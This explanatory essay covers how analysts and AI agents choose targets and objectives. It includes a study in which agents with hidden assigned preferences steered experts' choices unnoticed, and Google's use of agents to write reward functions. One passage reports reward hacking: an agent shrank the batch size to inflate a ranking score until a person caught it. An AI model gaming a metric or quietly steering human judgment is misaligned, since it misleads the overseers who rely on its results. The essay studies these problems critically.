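Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to advise a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to expand or end the service. The board had set a threshold of roughly a 3–4% gain in productivity but had not said how to measure productivity.

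The analysts used Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.8. To reach a recommendation, each analyst had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. For each choice, the researchers tossed a virtual coin to decide which option that analyst's agent would favour, and put the result in hidden instructions. The agent had to make the strongest honest case for that option. It could not invent data or conceal unwelcome results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted the assigned option.

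The choice of measure could easily change whether the board should keep the service. Suppose the service raises yield per hectare by 6% but also raises operating costs by 5%. The service clears the board's threshold if the board measures yield per hectare. But yield per unit of cost rises by only about 1%, so the board should end the service if it uses that measure.

There was no need for a group whose agent had no preference. A coin toss will match an analyst's choice half the time if the agent has no influence, even if every analyst would have picked yield per hectare anyway. The comparison was therefore between analysts whose agents leaned one way and those whose agents leaned the other. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press account, gives the results for each choice:

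| Choice | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measure | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or give more weight to farms that produce more | 90% |
| Comparison method | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or compare their levels after adjusting for other differences | 82% |
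| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% |

Overall, analysts followed the agent in 86% of these choices. Equivalently, switching the agent's preference from one option to the other changed the share of analysts who chose a given option by 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83).

In 38 cases, the analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. When the agent disagreed, 60% of these analysts changed their minds, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent argued against two of the choices in the plan, and the analyst accepted the agent's recommendation.

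The fifth coin toss, for the final recommendation, had a weaker effect. When the agent favoured expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it, a gap that could be due to chance. By then the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold, but the first four tosses had helped to produce that estimate. In an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned, those four tosses alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

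### Did the analysts notice?

Nobody suspected that the agent had an assigned preference, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study. After the task, the analysts explained their choices without access to the conversation. They remembered most of their choices, but 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

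Analysts' confidence ratings did not reveal the agent's influence. Those who followed the agent on all four choices averaged 71 out of 100, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, although with 50 participants the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

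Analysts who left the agent out of their explanations were not necessarily being dishonest. They were asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and a good argument is still a reason no matter who thought of it first. But their answers are poor evidence of independent judgment, because people whose coin had landed the other way gave equally confident reasons for the opposite choice.

### Who decided?

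The analysts had the expertise and the authority to overrule the agent, and they went against it in 14% of the choices. But many lacked a real comparison of the alternatives. The agent seldom explained why a competent person might prefer the other option. In 39% of the choices, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so it is hard to call those choices decisive. In other cases an analyst may have weighed the agent's argument and found it convincing, but the experiment cannot distinguish analysts who were convinced from those who went along without being convinced.

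Both options were defensible, so the 86% is not an error rate and does not show that experts accept bad advice. A reviewer looking for mistakes in their reports would have found nothing wrong with these choices. The figure is also weak evidence on whether AI is more persuasive than people, because the experiment had no group that worked with a human colleague who argued just as readily for one side. Such a colleague might have had a similar influence.

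The researchers assigned the agent's preferences by coin flip in this experiment. Outside the laboratory, its preferences come from the developer's training and any instructions a company adds. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Ten organisations that each hired an analyst and used this agent might therefore receive matching reports and mistake them for independent confirmation.

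The experiment was also limited to one task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, so a specialist working in her own field might resist more. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers publicly registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had begun.

Eleven other analysts did the task without AI. Six of them made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used Claude Code. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with Claude Code. The eleven chose to work without AI, so the agent may not explain the whole difference. Even so, if the city banned agents, it could get more independent analyses but also more wrong ones.

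In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) had twenty professionals do the same data-science hiring test with the same agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's work, and as a result completed less of the test.

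### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers can commit to an analysis before they see the results, so they can't pick the method that gives the answer they like. How well this works depends on how much of the analysis they fix. Bertran and colleagues gave every agent the exact quantity to estimate, but the results still varied widely because the agents chose everything else.

More detailed instructions work better. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models to write code that would help a child welfare agency decide which reports to investigate. The code had to predict which children would be reported again. Some children in the records were not reported again because their families received help after the first report. A predictive model that ignores this will rate such children as safe and may advise the agency to leave similar families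 without help. One solution is to train the model only on cases the agency did not investigate, provided that the records capture the relevant differences between those cases and the ones it did investigate.

Without guidance, none of the six older models accounted for the effect of past help in this task, and the five newer ones did so in 23% of their responses. When the instructions specified the quantity to estimate, the necessary assumption and the procedure, at least 99% of responses got it right. For the newer models, a plain description of how the agency's decisions affect the records was nearly always enough, but someone at the agency has to know this and write it down. Reading the model's explanation does not replace checking its code, because in 57% of the newer models' unguided responses on child welfare, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not correct for it.

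A plan can also fail because nobody follows it, as the analyst who spent 40 minutes on one discovered. The city could require anyone who departs from a plan to give a written reason and get a second person's agreement.

When nobody has fixed the plan, analysts may still be able to correct for an agent's choices. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) considers an agent that looks at data on teenagers and adults before deciding which group to test. If a treatment has no effect on either group, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive at the usual threshold. With two independent tests, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%, so an agent that reports only the better result makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Unlike a researcher, who cannot forget what she has seen, an agent can be made to repeat its selection from the start. Analysts could,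 for example, run the agent on many copies of the data, shuffled to remove any real effect, and count how often it still reports an effect.

### Running many analyses

Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing a range of defensible analyses together with the instructions the agents received. This would be easy for the farming cooperative. Four choices with two options each give 16 analyses, and a table of all 16 would show the board whether its decision depended on the outcome measure or on something else.

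The football study and its AI successor are good evidence that this approach exposes disagreement that a single analysis would hide, but they do not show that it leads to better decisions. Running one agent 16 times also may not produce 16 different analyses, because Claude Code consistently chose the same options when it had no instructions. Someone would have to specify the alternatives or vary the models.

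Counting results is not a sound way to choose between them either, because if 12 of the 16 analyses favoured expansion, the list might simply have contained more variations of one approach. Income averaging, the method used in Robodebt, did not belong on the list because it was unlawful. Organisations also have to weigh different kinds of evidence. In 2025, OpenAI gave favourable test results more weight than its testers' doubts about an update to GPT-4o, one of the language models behind ChatGPT.

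### Asking for alternatives first

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's view before giving their own. In about three-quarters of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, thinks users can get much of the benefit now by giving the agent standing instructions to point out each choice and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently.

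This proposal is sensible, but the experiment did not test it, and the closest evidence is mixed. Among analysts who had already taken a position when the agent contradicted them, 40% held to it and most gave way. Across all choices, analysts went against the agent only 14% of the time. Having a view first may therefore help, although people with firm opinions may also be more likely to state them early. A proper test would randomly assign some analysts an agent that argues both sides and see whether the coin toss then mattered less.

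Some of these choices were not the analyst's to make. Productivity could mean more crops per hectare or more crops for the money, and the choice depended on what the cooperative's members wanted from the service. Statistical expertise could not settle that, but an analyst or an agent could have asked the board.

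## How people choose what a model predicts or optimises

An organisation that builds a model has to turn a goal, such as finding good employees, into a target variable that can be measured. This work is called problem formulation. Researchers who have observed and questioned data scientists describe a process in which the target keeps changing until it fits the available data, whereas practical guides tend to place the work in a meeting at the start of a project.

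### What counts as a good lead

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) draws on six months of fieldwork, including more than 50 interviews, with the data science team of an American e-commerce and media company. One of the two researchers worked on the team in 2017. They follow a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car and sells those details to dealers as "leads". The project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

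Staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They did agree that a good lead brought the dealer business, and the definition then changed several times:

| What a "good lead" meant | Why the team moved on |
|---|---|
| Someone who brings the dealer business | Too vague to predict |
| Someone whom this particular dealer would finance | Few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved |
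| Someone with a high credit score | CarCorp had scores for only about 10% of leads, in ranges that overlapped |
| Someone with a credit score above 500 | The model could not classify people near 500 |

The figure of 500 came from market analysis and word of mouth in the trade. It appealed to the team partly because it made the overlapping ranges easier to handle: a data scientist no longer had to reconcile 376–425 with 401–450, because both were below 500. But many people were in the 476–525 range, which straddled 500, and the model's accuracy was at best slightly better than a coin toss. Free tax data did not help. The team considered buying data from a credit bureau, but could not tell whether it would help without paying for it. The company halted the project two months later.

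The two main targets would have treated borrowers differently. A model of dealers' decisions could send a woman with a credit score of 480 to a dealer who had financed people like her before, whereas a cut-off at 500 would exclude her everywhere. But the model would also learn dealers' prejudices, and the cut-off might bring them customers they had previously turned away. Passi and Barocas do not say which target is fairer, and the staff never discussed the question.

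The team knew about both targets and preferred the one based on dealers' decisions. They dropped it for lack of data, although the data scientists had urged the company to collect more, so they could have kept it, but doing so would have been slow and expensive. Nobody made a decisive choice about whether people below 500 should ever reach a dealer, and if the model had worked, a rule of thumb would have settled it. This was one project that never reached customers, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in several others at the company.

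### Making do with the data at hand

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, looked for the same process elsewhere. They interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in healthcare, about past projects, then gave them a hypothetical project to work through. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for building something from whatever materials are available.

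The interviewees balanced five criteria when choosing a target. They wanted one that measured the right thing (validity) and that a model could predict well. It also had to be simple enough to explain and maintain, usable in other places, and feasible with the data and staff time available. When a target failed on one criterion, they changed it and checked again.

One interviewee, a data scientist, was building a model to predict health complications in people with diabetes. Heart disease, the first target, was hard to predict, so the data scientist replaced it with a measure of kidney function. This measure was closely related to the blood markers that the model already used as inputs, so the model's accuracy might have come more from this overlap than from any ability to predict illness. The data scientist accepted this weakness because the project was meant to demonstrate a new method,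 but would have worried more about it if the model were being used in a clinic.

This was a decisive choice, since the data scientist knew both outcomes and picked one. But they picked kidney function because it was easier to predict, which has no bearing on which complication matters more to patients. Guerdan and colleagues found that interviewees were often flexible about validity but strict about performance. One would drop a project if its model scored below 0.7 on a common measure, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Validity is easier to compromise on because no single number measures it.

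Another interviewee, a data scientist, wanted to measure students' "work ethic". He or she predicted each student's school grades from standardised test scores and treated the difference between actual and predicted grades as effort. If a student's test scores predict a grade average of 3.4 and she has 2.9, the gap of −0.5 counts as poor work ethic. The results matched later graduation rates quite well. Yet a student who works nights to support her family could have the same gap, and it would be unfair for a university to judge her character by it.

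The measure of success can distort a model even if the target is sound. An interviewee who built software to mark essays from one to six first tuned it to a popular measure of agreement with human markers, and it almost never gave a six. The measure penalises disagreements by the square of their size, which favours marks nearer the middle of the likely range. Suppose an essay has a 50% chance of getting a six from a human marker, a 30% chance of a five and a 20% chance of a four. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.1 for predicting six, but only 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7 for predicting five. Students were submitting dozens of drafts in pursuit of a perfect mark, so the team switched to a measure that let the software give sixes.

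The 15 interviewees came from the researchers' professional networks and mostly described projects from memory, so the study is better evidence of how targets change than of how often they change for bad reasons.

### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so software helps to choose who gets a place. Suppose that one place is left and there are two candidates:

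| | Active chronic conditions | Medical costs in the past year | Rank by conditions | Rank by costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 5 | $6,000 | 1 | 2 |
| Patient B | 2 | $14,000 | 2 | 1 |

Patient A might have diabetes and failing kidneys but live two hours from a clinic and so get little care, while Patient B had an expensive knee operation this year. If next year is similar, a model that predicts costs will rank B higher and a model that predicts illness will rank A higher, and both predictions could be accurate.

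*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a widely used commercial product. The researchers had rare access to the product's inputs, predictions and objective, and to the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large hospital. The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs, and the hospital automatically put forward the 3% with the highest scores for extra help.

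At the score needed to qualify, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. The model's cost predictions were about right for both groups, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so the predictions understated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the lower spending, including transport, discrimination and lower trust in doctors. A developer who tested the model only on costs would not have found this problem.

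The researchers then trained three models on the same kind of records, changing only the target:

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

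Predicting conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients among those who qualified, and the selected group still accounted for a large share of spending. The paper's best-known figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in illness disappeared. The figure shows how large the gap was, but none of the retrained models would have fully closed it.

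Doctors could also consider lower-scoring patients for the programme, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so doctors are not responsible for the whole difference. Changing the target still corrected far more of the bias than reviewing individual cases did.

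Cost was a convenient target because insurers already record it, and a reasonable one because the programmes exist partly to save money. It was also the industry's convention. When the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, compared ten leading algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted costs. Obermeyer and colleagues studied the algorithm but not how its maker designed it, so they cannot show whether anyone at the company considered predicting illness. If the company simply followed the convention, it did not make a decisive choice between cost and illness.

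After hearing about the findings, the company repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It and the researchers then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted costs. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active conditions than White patients under the old target and 7,758 more under the new one, a reduction of 84%.

If a target combines conditions and costs, someone has to choose the weights. Suppose a patient's score is the number of conditions plus *k* points for every $1,000 of costs. Patient A scores 5 + 6*k* and Patient B scores 2 + 14*k*, so B ranks above A when *k* exceeds 0.375. Neither conditions nor costs measure how much a patient would gain from the programme. A nurse might be able to do more for someone with two conditions than for someone with five, although health systems assume that the neediest patients benefit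 most.

### Facebook's points for likes, comments and anger

Facebook ranks the posts in each user's feed using a formula with many weighted parts. In late 2017 the company worried that people were commenting, liking and resharing less. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave product managers a new goal of helping people interact more with friends and family. He said publicly that this would improve users' well-being. Internal documents reviewed in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) show that staff also wanted to reverse the decline in activity.

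Facebook called its new top-level metric "meaningful social interactions". According to an internal note described in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (Metz, 2021), a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, and a reply to an event invitation earned 15. A comment, message or reshare of some substance earned 30. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

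Facebook staff set the values in the formula in little more than a month. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also used experiments that had given some posts extra likes or comments to estimate how many more posts people would write in response. The formula therefore combined a measure of what people value with a measure of what keeps them posting. Facebook told Metz that it tested three versions on some of its users before the launch.

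One employee asked before the launch whether giving reactions five times the weight of a like would favour controversial posts. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace what happened to the weights afterwards. To see the effect, imagine a family photo with 40 likes, 4 "love" reactions and 2 long comments, and a political post with 10 likes, 20 "angry" reactions and 2 long comments. If nothing else in the formula changed, their scores would be:

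| | Weight of "love" | Weight of "angry" | Family photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 5 | 5 | 120 | 170 |
| Later in 2018 | 4 | 4 | 116 | 150 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 106 | 100 |
| Autumn 2020 | 2 | 0 | 108 | 70 |

A click on Facebook's "angry" reaction does not show whether someone wants to see more posts like that one. Zuckerberg once encouraged people to use the reaction to show that they disliked something, although it led the software to show them more of it. A developer who rewards a chatbot for its users' ratings faces a similar problem. In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and toxic posts. Staff proposed lowering the weight of angry reactions that year, but the company decided not to treat emotions differently.

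Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero in 2020, after further research found that people disliked getting them on their own posts. Public relations also played a part. Metz quotes a document in which staff asked the communications team whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". After the change, the company's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before.

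Several of these choices were decisive. Zuckerberg picked the goal, and the people who kept the angry weight in 2019 had seen both the evidence and an alternative. It is less clear whether the original decision to weight all the emoji equally was decisive. A colleague replied "It's possible" to the employee's warning, but that does not show that anyone with authority compared separate weights.

The metric also affected later decisions about correcting it. In April 2020 a team proposed to stop boosting posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares, a change that had already reduced false content about health and civic issues. According to a staff memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it if it substantially reduced meaningful social interactions. An organisation that uses a metric to judge corrections to that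 same metric will tend to reject the ones that make the most difference.

Staff could also change a setting without changing what people saw. Facebook could push a harmful post down the feed by halving its score. Most posts scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that some scored as much as a billion, so they stayed at the top even after their scores were halved. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes internal documents in which some employees thought the ranking system was too complex to get right.

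How much harm the formula did outside Facebook is disputed. One Polish party told the company that it had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80% because of the change, but parties have an interest in blaming the algorithm for their own tactics. In a memo defending the change, Facebook pointed out that political polarisation in the United States began to rise decades before social media existed. This is a fair reply to the claim that Facebook caused polarisation, but it does not address the finding by Facebook's own researchers that the formula rewarded outrage.

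### Making the choice explicit

Many proposals for improving the choice of target start with writing it down. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that early modelling decisions get less scrutiny than later technical ones, partly because people forget them. The person who acts on a model often sees only a number. A hospital manager who reads "risk score: 97" may not realise that it means expected spending. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* cites work by Jacobs and Wallach, who want developers to state the assumptions that connect what they measure to what they care about. For the health algorithm, one sentence would have been enough: "We assume that equally sick patients cost the same." Doctors could then have challenged that assumption, and an analyst could have checked it in an afternoon.

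A stricter version would make a team commit to its target before training any model. Guerdan and colleagues think this would prevent the improvisation that data scientists depend on, and they cite an earlier study in which data scientists feared the same. They suggest setting minimum standards in advance for each criterion, including validity, so that a team can change its target but cannot quietly lower its standards. They have not tested this suggestion. If CarCorp's team had required any substitute target to agree with the dealers' decisions it did have, for example, it would have had a reason to stop sooner.

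One interviewee, a data scientist, wanted to know whether changes to an online maths course helped struggling readers, but had reading test scores from only a few schools. The team used pupils' behaviour in an early lesson as a proxy for reading ability, and checked the proxy against those scores before relying on it at other schools.

Comparing several targets is the best-supported way to choose one. Obermeyer and colleagues showed how much the choice mattered using only existing records, on which they trained models with different targets. Their results led the manufacturer to try another target, but they measured who would qualify, not whether anyone became healthier. Few tools make such comparisons easy, since most software for data scientists is designed for use after they have picked a target. The same comparison would be useful when a language model proposes the target.

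Comparing ways to label data sometimes cannot show which is best. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines predictions of neurological recovery after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered, so a developer has to assume an answer or leave the patient out. The paper describes cases in which several ways of filling such gaps are equally justifiable, because each depends on assumptions that are unverifiable or known to be false. A hospital can still compare the resulting models and tell doctors where the predictions differ, but more analysis will not reveal the correct label.

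The people affected could also take part. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends discussing goals, criteria for success and risks with them and other stakeholders before anyone looks at the data. An early meeting could well have raised the possibility that sick people who struggle to get care would appear to cost little. One early meeting would not have been enough at CarCorp, where the cut-off of 500 appeared only after the team had tried to use the data. Borrowers would have needed a second meeting when the target changed, and someone responsible for calling it.

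An organisation can also consult people without letting them decide. Facebook asked tens of thousands of users what they valued, and many said they cared little about having their posts reshared. Its ranking system still gave a reshare with no added comment five times the weight of a like. The users never saw the weights, so they could not object to them.

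## Software that chooses targets and reward functions

Facebook's staff spent almost three years revising the weight of one emoji in their ranking formula. Google now has software that writes such formulas for YouTube and tests them on viewers. Other companies have built similar systems, and researchers have begun to test whether language models pick a sensible target when they aren't given one.

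### A search around a model

YouTube ranks the videos it suggests on the page where someone is watching a video. The ranking model learns from a reward function that combines signals such as watch time and survey answers. This reward is a proxy for Google's goal of long-term viewer satisfaction. The model cannot learn from satisfaction directly because Google can observe it only through slow, noisy measurements of live traffic.

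Wang and colleagues, who built the YouTube system, therefore divide the problem into two levels. At the lower level, ordinary training finds the model's internal numbers, *θ*, that best fit the proxy:

*θ*\*(*Φ*) = the *θ* that minimises *L*(*D*; *θ*, *Φ*).

Here *D* is the log of past viewing and *L* is the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the reward. *Φ* is the configuration, which includes the training method, the model's structure and the definition of the reward itself. The upper level searches for the best configuration:

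*Φ*\* = the *Φ* that maximises *M*(*θ*\*(*Φ*)), subject to *G*(*Φ*) ≤ *C*.

*M* stands for the top-level metrics, which Google measures on real viewers, and *G* stands for quantities that must stay within a limit *C*, such as the cost of training.

Suppose one reward counts clicks and another counts only clicks that lead to a long view. Training produces the best model it can for each reward. The upper level then shows both models' rankings to viewers and keeps the model that does better on *M*, which might be how many people return the following week. A model could predict clicks very well and still lose. Engineers used to run this search by hand, but Wang and colleagues used AI agents built on Google's Gemini language models to run it. People still have to supply *M*, because software that chooses an objective needs a higher objective to judge its choice by.

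### How the software writes a reward

Two agents share a journal of every configuration they have tried and how it performed. The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs and score the results on recorded data. The online agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates, gives the best ones a share of live traffic, collects metrics, and ends experiments on candidates that have dropped down the ranking.

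Instructions give the offline agent one of three roles. When its role is to change the training method or the model's structure, it can compare candidates by their loss. This comparison isn't valid when the agent changes the reward, because the loss then measures something different. A model that predicts only clicks will usually have a lower loss than one that predicts both clicks and satisfaction, because clicks are easier to predict.

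When the agent writes rewards, it therefore uses a different measure of success. It searches viewing logs for patterns, writes a new reward based on them, and trains a model on that reward. It then checks how closely the model's predictions match behaviour that Google considers desirable, such as long views.

One of the rewards that YouTube tested this way began as (*A* + *B*) × *C*, where the letters stand for signals that Google has not disclosed. The agent multiplied it by a new factor that reflects whether the viewer is actively engaging with content on the site. The factor has the form

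the larger of *f* and 1 − *x*/*k*,

where *x* is a quantity from the logs that cannot fall below zero. Google has not published *x*, *f* or *k*, but *x* presumably measures inactivity, since a larger *x* lowers the reward. With *f* at 0.5 and *k* at 10, a view worth 20 points would keep 16 of them if *x* were 2, and 10 of them if *x* were 8.

A separate change adjusted four numbers in the reward without altering its structure. The online agent found the new values in two weeks, using only live experiments. Engineers had tried for several months without finding values that improved both metrics they cared about.

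### What the new rewards achieved

Wang and colleagues report the effect of each change on a metric for YouTube as a whole and on one for the page where it ranks the videos, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Change to the reward | YouTube as a whole | The page itself |
|---|---|---|
| New factor for active engagement | +0.05% (0.02% to 0.08%) | +0.17% (0.13% to 0.22%) |
| Four adjusted numbers | +0.05% (0.01% to 0.08%) | +0.21% (0.13% to 0.29%) |

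These effects are small, as improvements to a mature product usually are. Wang and colleagues also reviewed every launch on the page over six months. On average, the agents' changes, including those to the training method and the model's structure, outperformed 64% of manual launches on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the page's own metric. Only changes that pass testing are launched, so the comparison does not count the agents' ideas that failed.

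The agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for engineers working by hand. An experiment used to take one to ten hours of an engineer's time and now takes none. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months. Training and testing each candidate still costs as much as before, so the total computing bill grows with the number of experiments.

Running so many experiments also produces more results that look good by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the effects on the page itself, because they are so far from zero. The YouTube-wide effects are less certain, particularly the one whose interval starts at 0.01%.

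### What YouTube's engineers kept

An engineer gives the offline agent a research idea at the start and reviews the metrics from the live experiment at the end. Engineers also write the agents' instructions. The published prompt lists the online metrics "in order of importance" and adds a guardrail, a limit that a change must not breach. In the example, one metric may rise by no more than 1%. The prompt identifies the metrics by number instead of name, so outsiders cannot tell what YouTube is trying to increase.

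Ranking metrics by importance does not fully specify how to trade one off against another. Suppose candidate A raises the top metric by 0.05% but lowers the next one by 0.30%, while candidate B raises them by 0.04% and 0.20%. Following the order strictly favours A, though many engineers would prefer B. They could state how much of one metric they would give up for a gain in the other. Otherwise, the language model has to interpret the order each time it ranks the candidates.

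The engineer could decide the reward at her final review, but only if she reads the new formula, understands what behaviour it discourages, and can reject it even though the metrics have improved. If she sees only the metrics, she is approving a result without assessing the reward itself. The review also comes after the live experiment, so viewers may already have received rankings based on a reward that no person had read.

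### How often agents change the objective

YouTube's system has a role devoted to rewards, but agents with a more general assignment seldom change the objective. *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents six working recommendation models and 12 hours to improve each one. The agents improved the models' scores by 16.1% on average, though on one task most of them made the model worse.

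The researchers then had a language model sort the agents' 4,425 experiments by the kind of change they made:

| Kind of change | Share of experiments |
|---|---|
| Combining the predictions of several models | 59.0% |
| Adjusting numerical settings | 26.2% |
| Changing the training procedure | 6.6% |
| Changing how the model represents its input data | 4.2% |
| Changing the model's structure | 3.1% |
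| Changing the objective | 1.0% |

Tian and colleagues count only the last three as changes to the core algorithm, 8.3% of the total. About 44 experiments changed the objective.

In a further test, the researchers gave one agent a library of methods from research papers and winning competition entries. Its scores were 13.35% higher on average than when it generated eight ideas at a time and chose among them. The agent could implement unusual methods but rarely proposed them itself. Wang and colleagues noticed something similar at YouTube. Unless instructed to balance safe changes with bold ones, their agent would propose a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11.

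The agents had a fixed score to raise, and combining several models was a dependable way to do it. Nobody had asked them to design objectives, so the 1.0% figure does not show that they are bad at it. An organisation that wants its agents to reconsider the objective will probably have to ask them to.

### Raising the score without improving the model

Agents sometimes raise a score in a way that defeats its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from another Google system, whose agents improve a model that picks items a user might like from a huge collection. The model trains on batches of examples, and for each user it must pick the right item from those in the same batch.

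In one session, the agent cut the batch size from about 8,000 to about 1,000, and the scores went up. They rose because each correct item was ranked against fewer wrong ones, not because the model had learned more about users. A model guessing at random would place the correct item in its top 50 about 0.6% of the time with 8,000 candidates and 5% of the time with 1,000. A person noticed this, and the team restored the earlier version.

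The same system also improved the model, raising its main ranking score by 19.9% in 41 experiments over about two days. The biggest improvement came from changing the training objective so that items people watched for longer counted more. The agent later refined this by using the square root of watch time, so that a 64-minute view counted eight times as much as a one-minute view. When Google tried the final model on real users, its measure of user satisfaction rose by 3.77%.

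The smaller batch and the watch-time weighting both raised the offline score, so telling them apart required someone who knew how the score worked. The square root also reflects a judgment about how much long viewing should matter, and the agent made that judgment by keeping the version that scored higher.

### Outcomes that past decisions have altered

A company that runs a recommender can test a new objective on live users within days, but a child welfare agency has less freedom to experiment with families, so it relies much more on choosing the right target at the start. The test by Zhang and Coston, in which the agency's help had changed some of the recorded outcomes, depends on the difference between two averages.

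Let *Y* be whether someone reports a child to the agency again within six months, and let *X* be everything the agency's records contain when the first report arrives. E[*Y* | *X*] is the average outcome for children with the same record, including those whose families received help. An agency deciding whom to investigate needs a different quantity, E[*Y*(0) | *X*], where *Y*(0) is the outcome if the agency does not investigate. Consider two invented groups of 100 children, with identical records within each group:

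| | Investigated, then reported again | Left alone, then reported again | Rate in all records | Estimated rate without investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 12 of 60 (20%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 32% | 50% |
| Group B | 3 of 10 (30%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 39% | 40% |

A model trained on all the records estimates E[*Y* | *X*] and ranks group B as riskier, but group A would be riskier if the agency did nothing.

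Training only on the children the agency did not investigate corrects this ranking, and so does giving those children extra weight. The agency did not investigate 40% of group A, so each of those children counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 children, and the 20 who were reported again represent 50 out of 100. Zhang and Coston also accepted models that take the agency's decision as an input, if the code sets that input to "not investigated" when making predictions.

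All these methods still depend on the records capturing the relevant differences. If staff investigated the families that sounded worse on the phone, and nobody recorded how they sounded, the true figure for group A is above 50%. The methods also work only if the agency left alone some children with each kind of record.

### How the models did

Besides the child welfare task, Zhang and Coston asked for code to help choose which patients should get extra care and which jobseekers should get training. Each request described the problem and the data and included ten sample rows. The researchers tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones in September, collecting 9,240 responses. A language model graded them, and one researcher checked a sample of the grades.

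The request came in seven versions. One gave no hint. Three described in plain language how the decision affects outcomes and how the organisation would use the predictions, with varying detail about the target. The other three were technical and gave the target and assumption in formal notation, the procedure to follow, or all of these. The table shows the share of responses whose code estimated the right quantity. "Plain description" is the plain-language version that did not state the target.

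| Setting | Models | No hint | Plain description | Full instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | Older | 0% | 51% | 99% |
| | Newer | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| Healthcare | Older | 0% | 57% | 100% |
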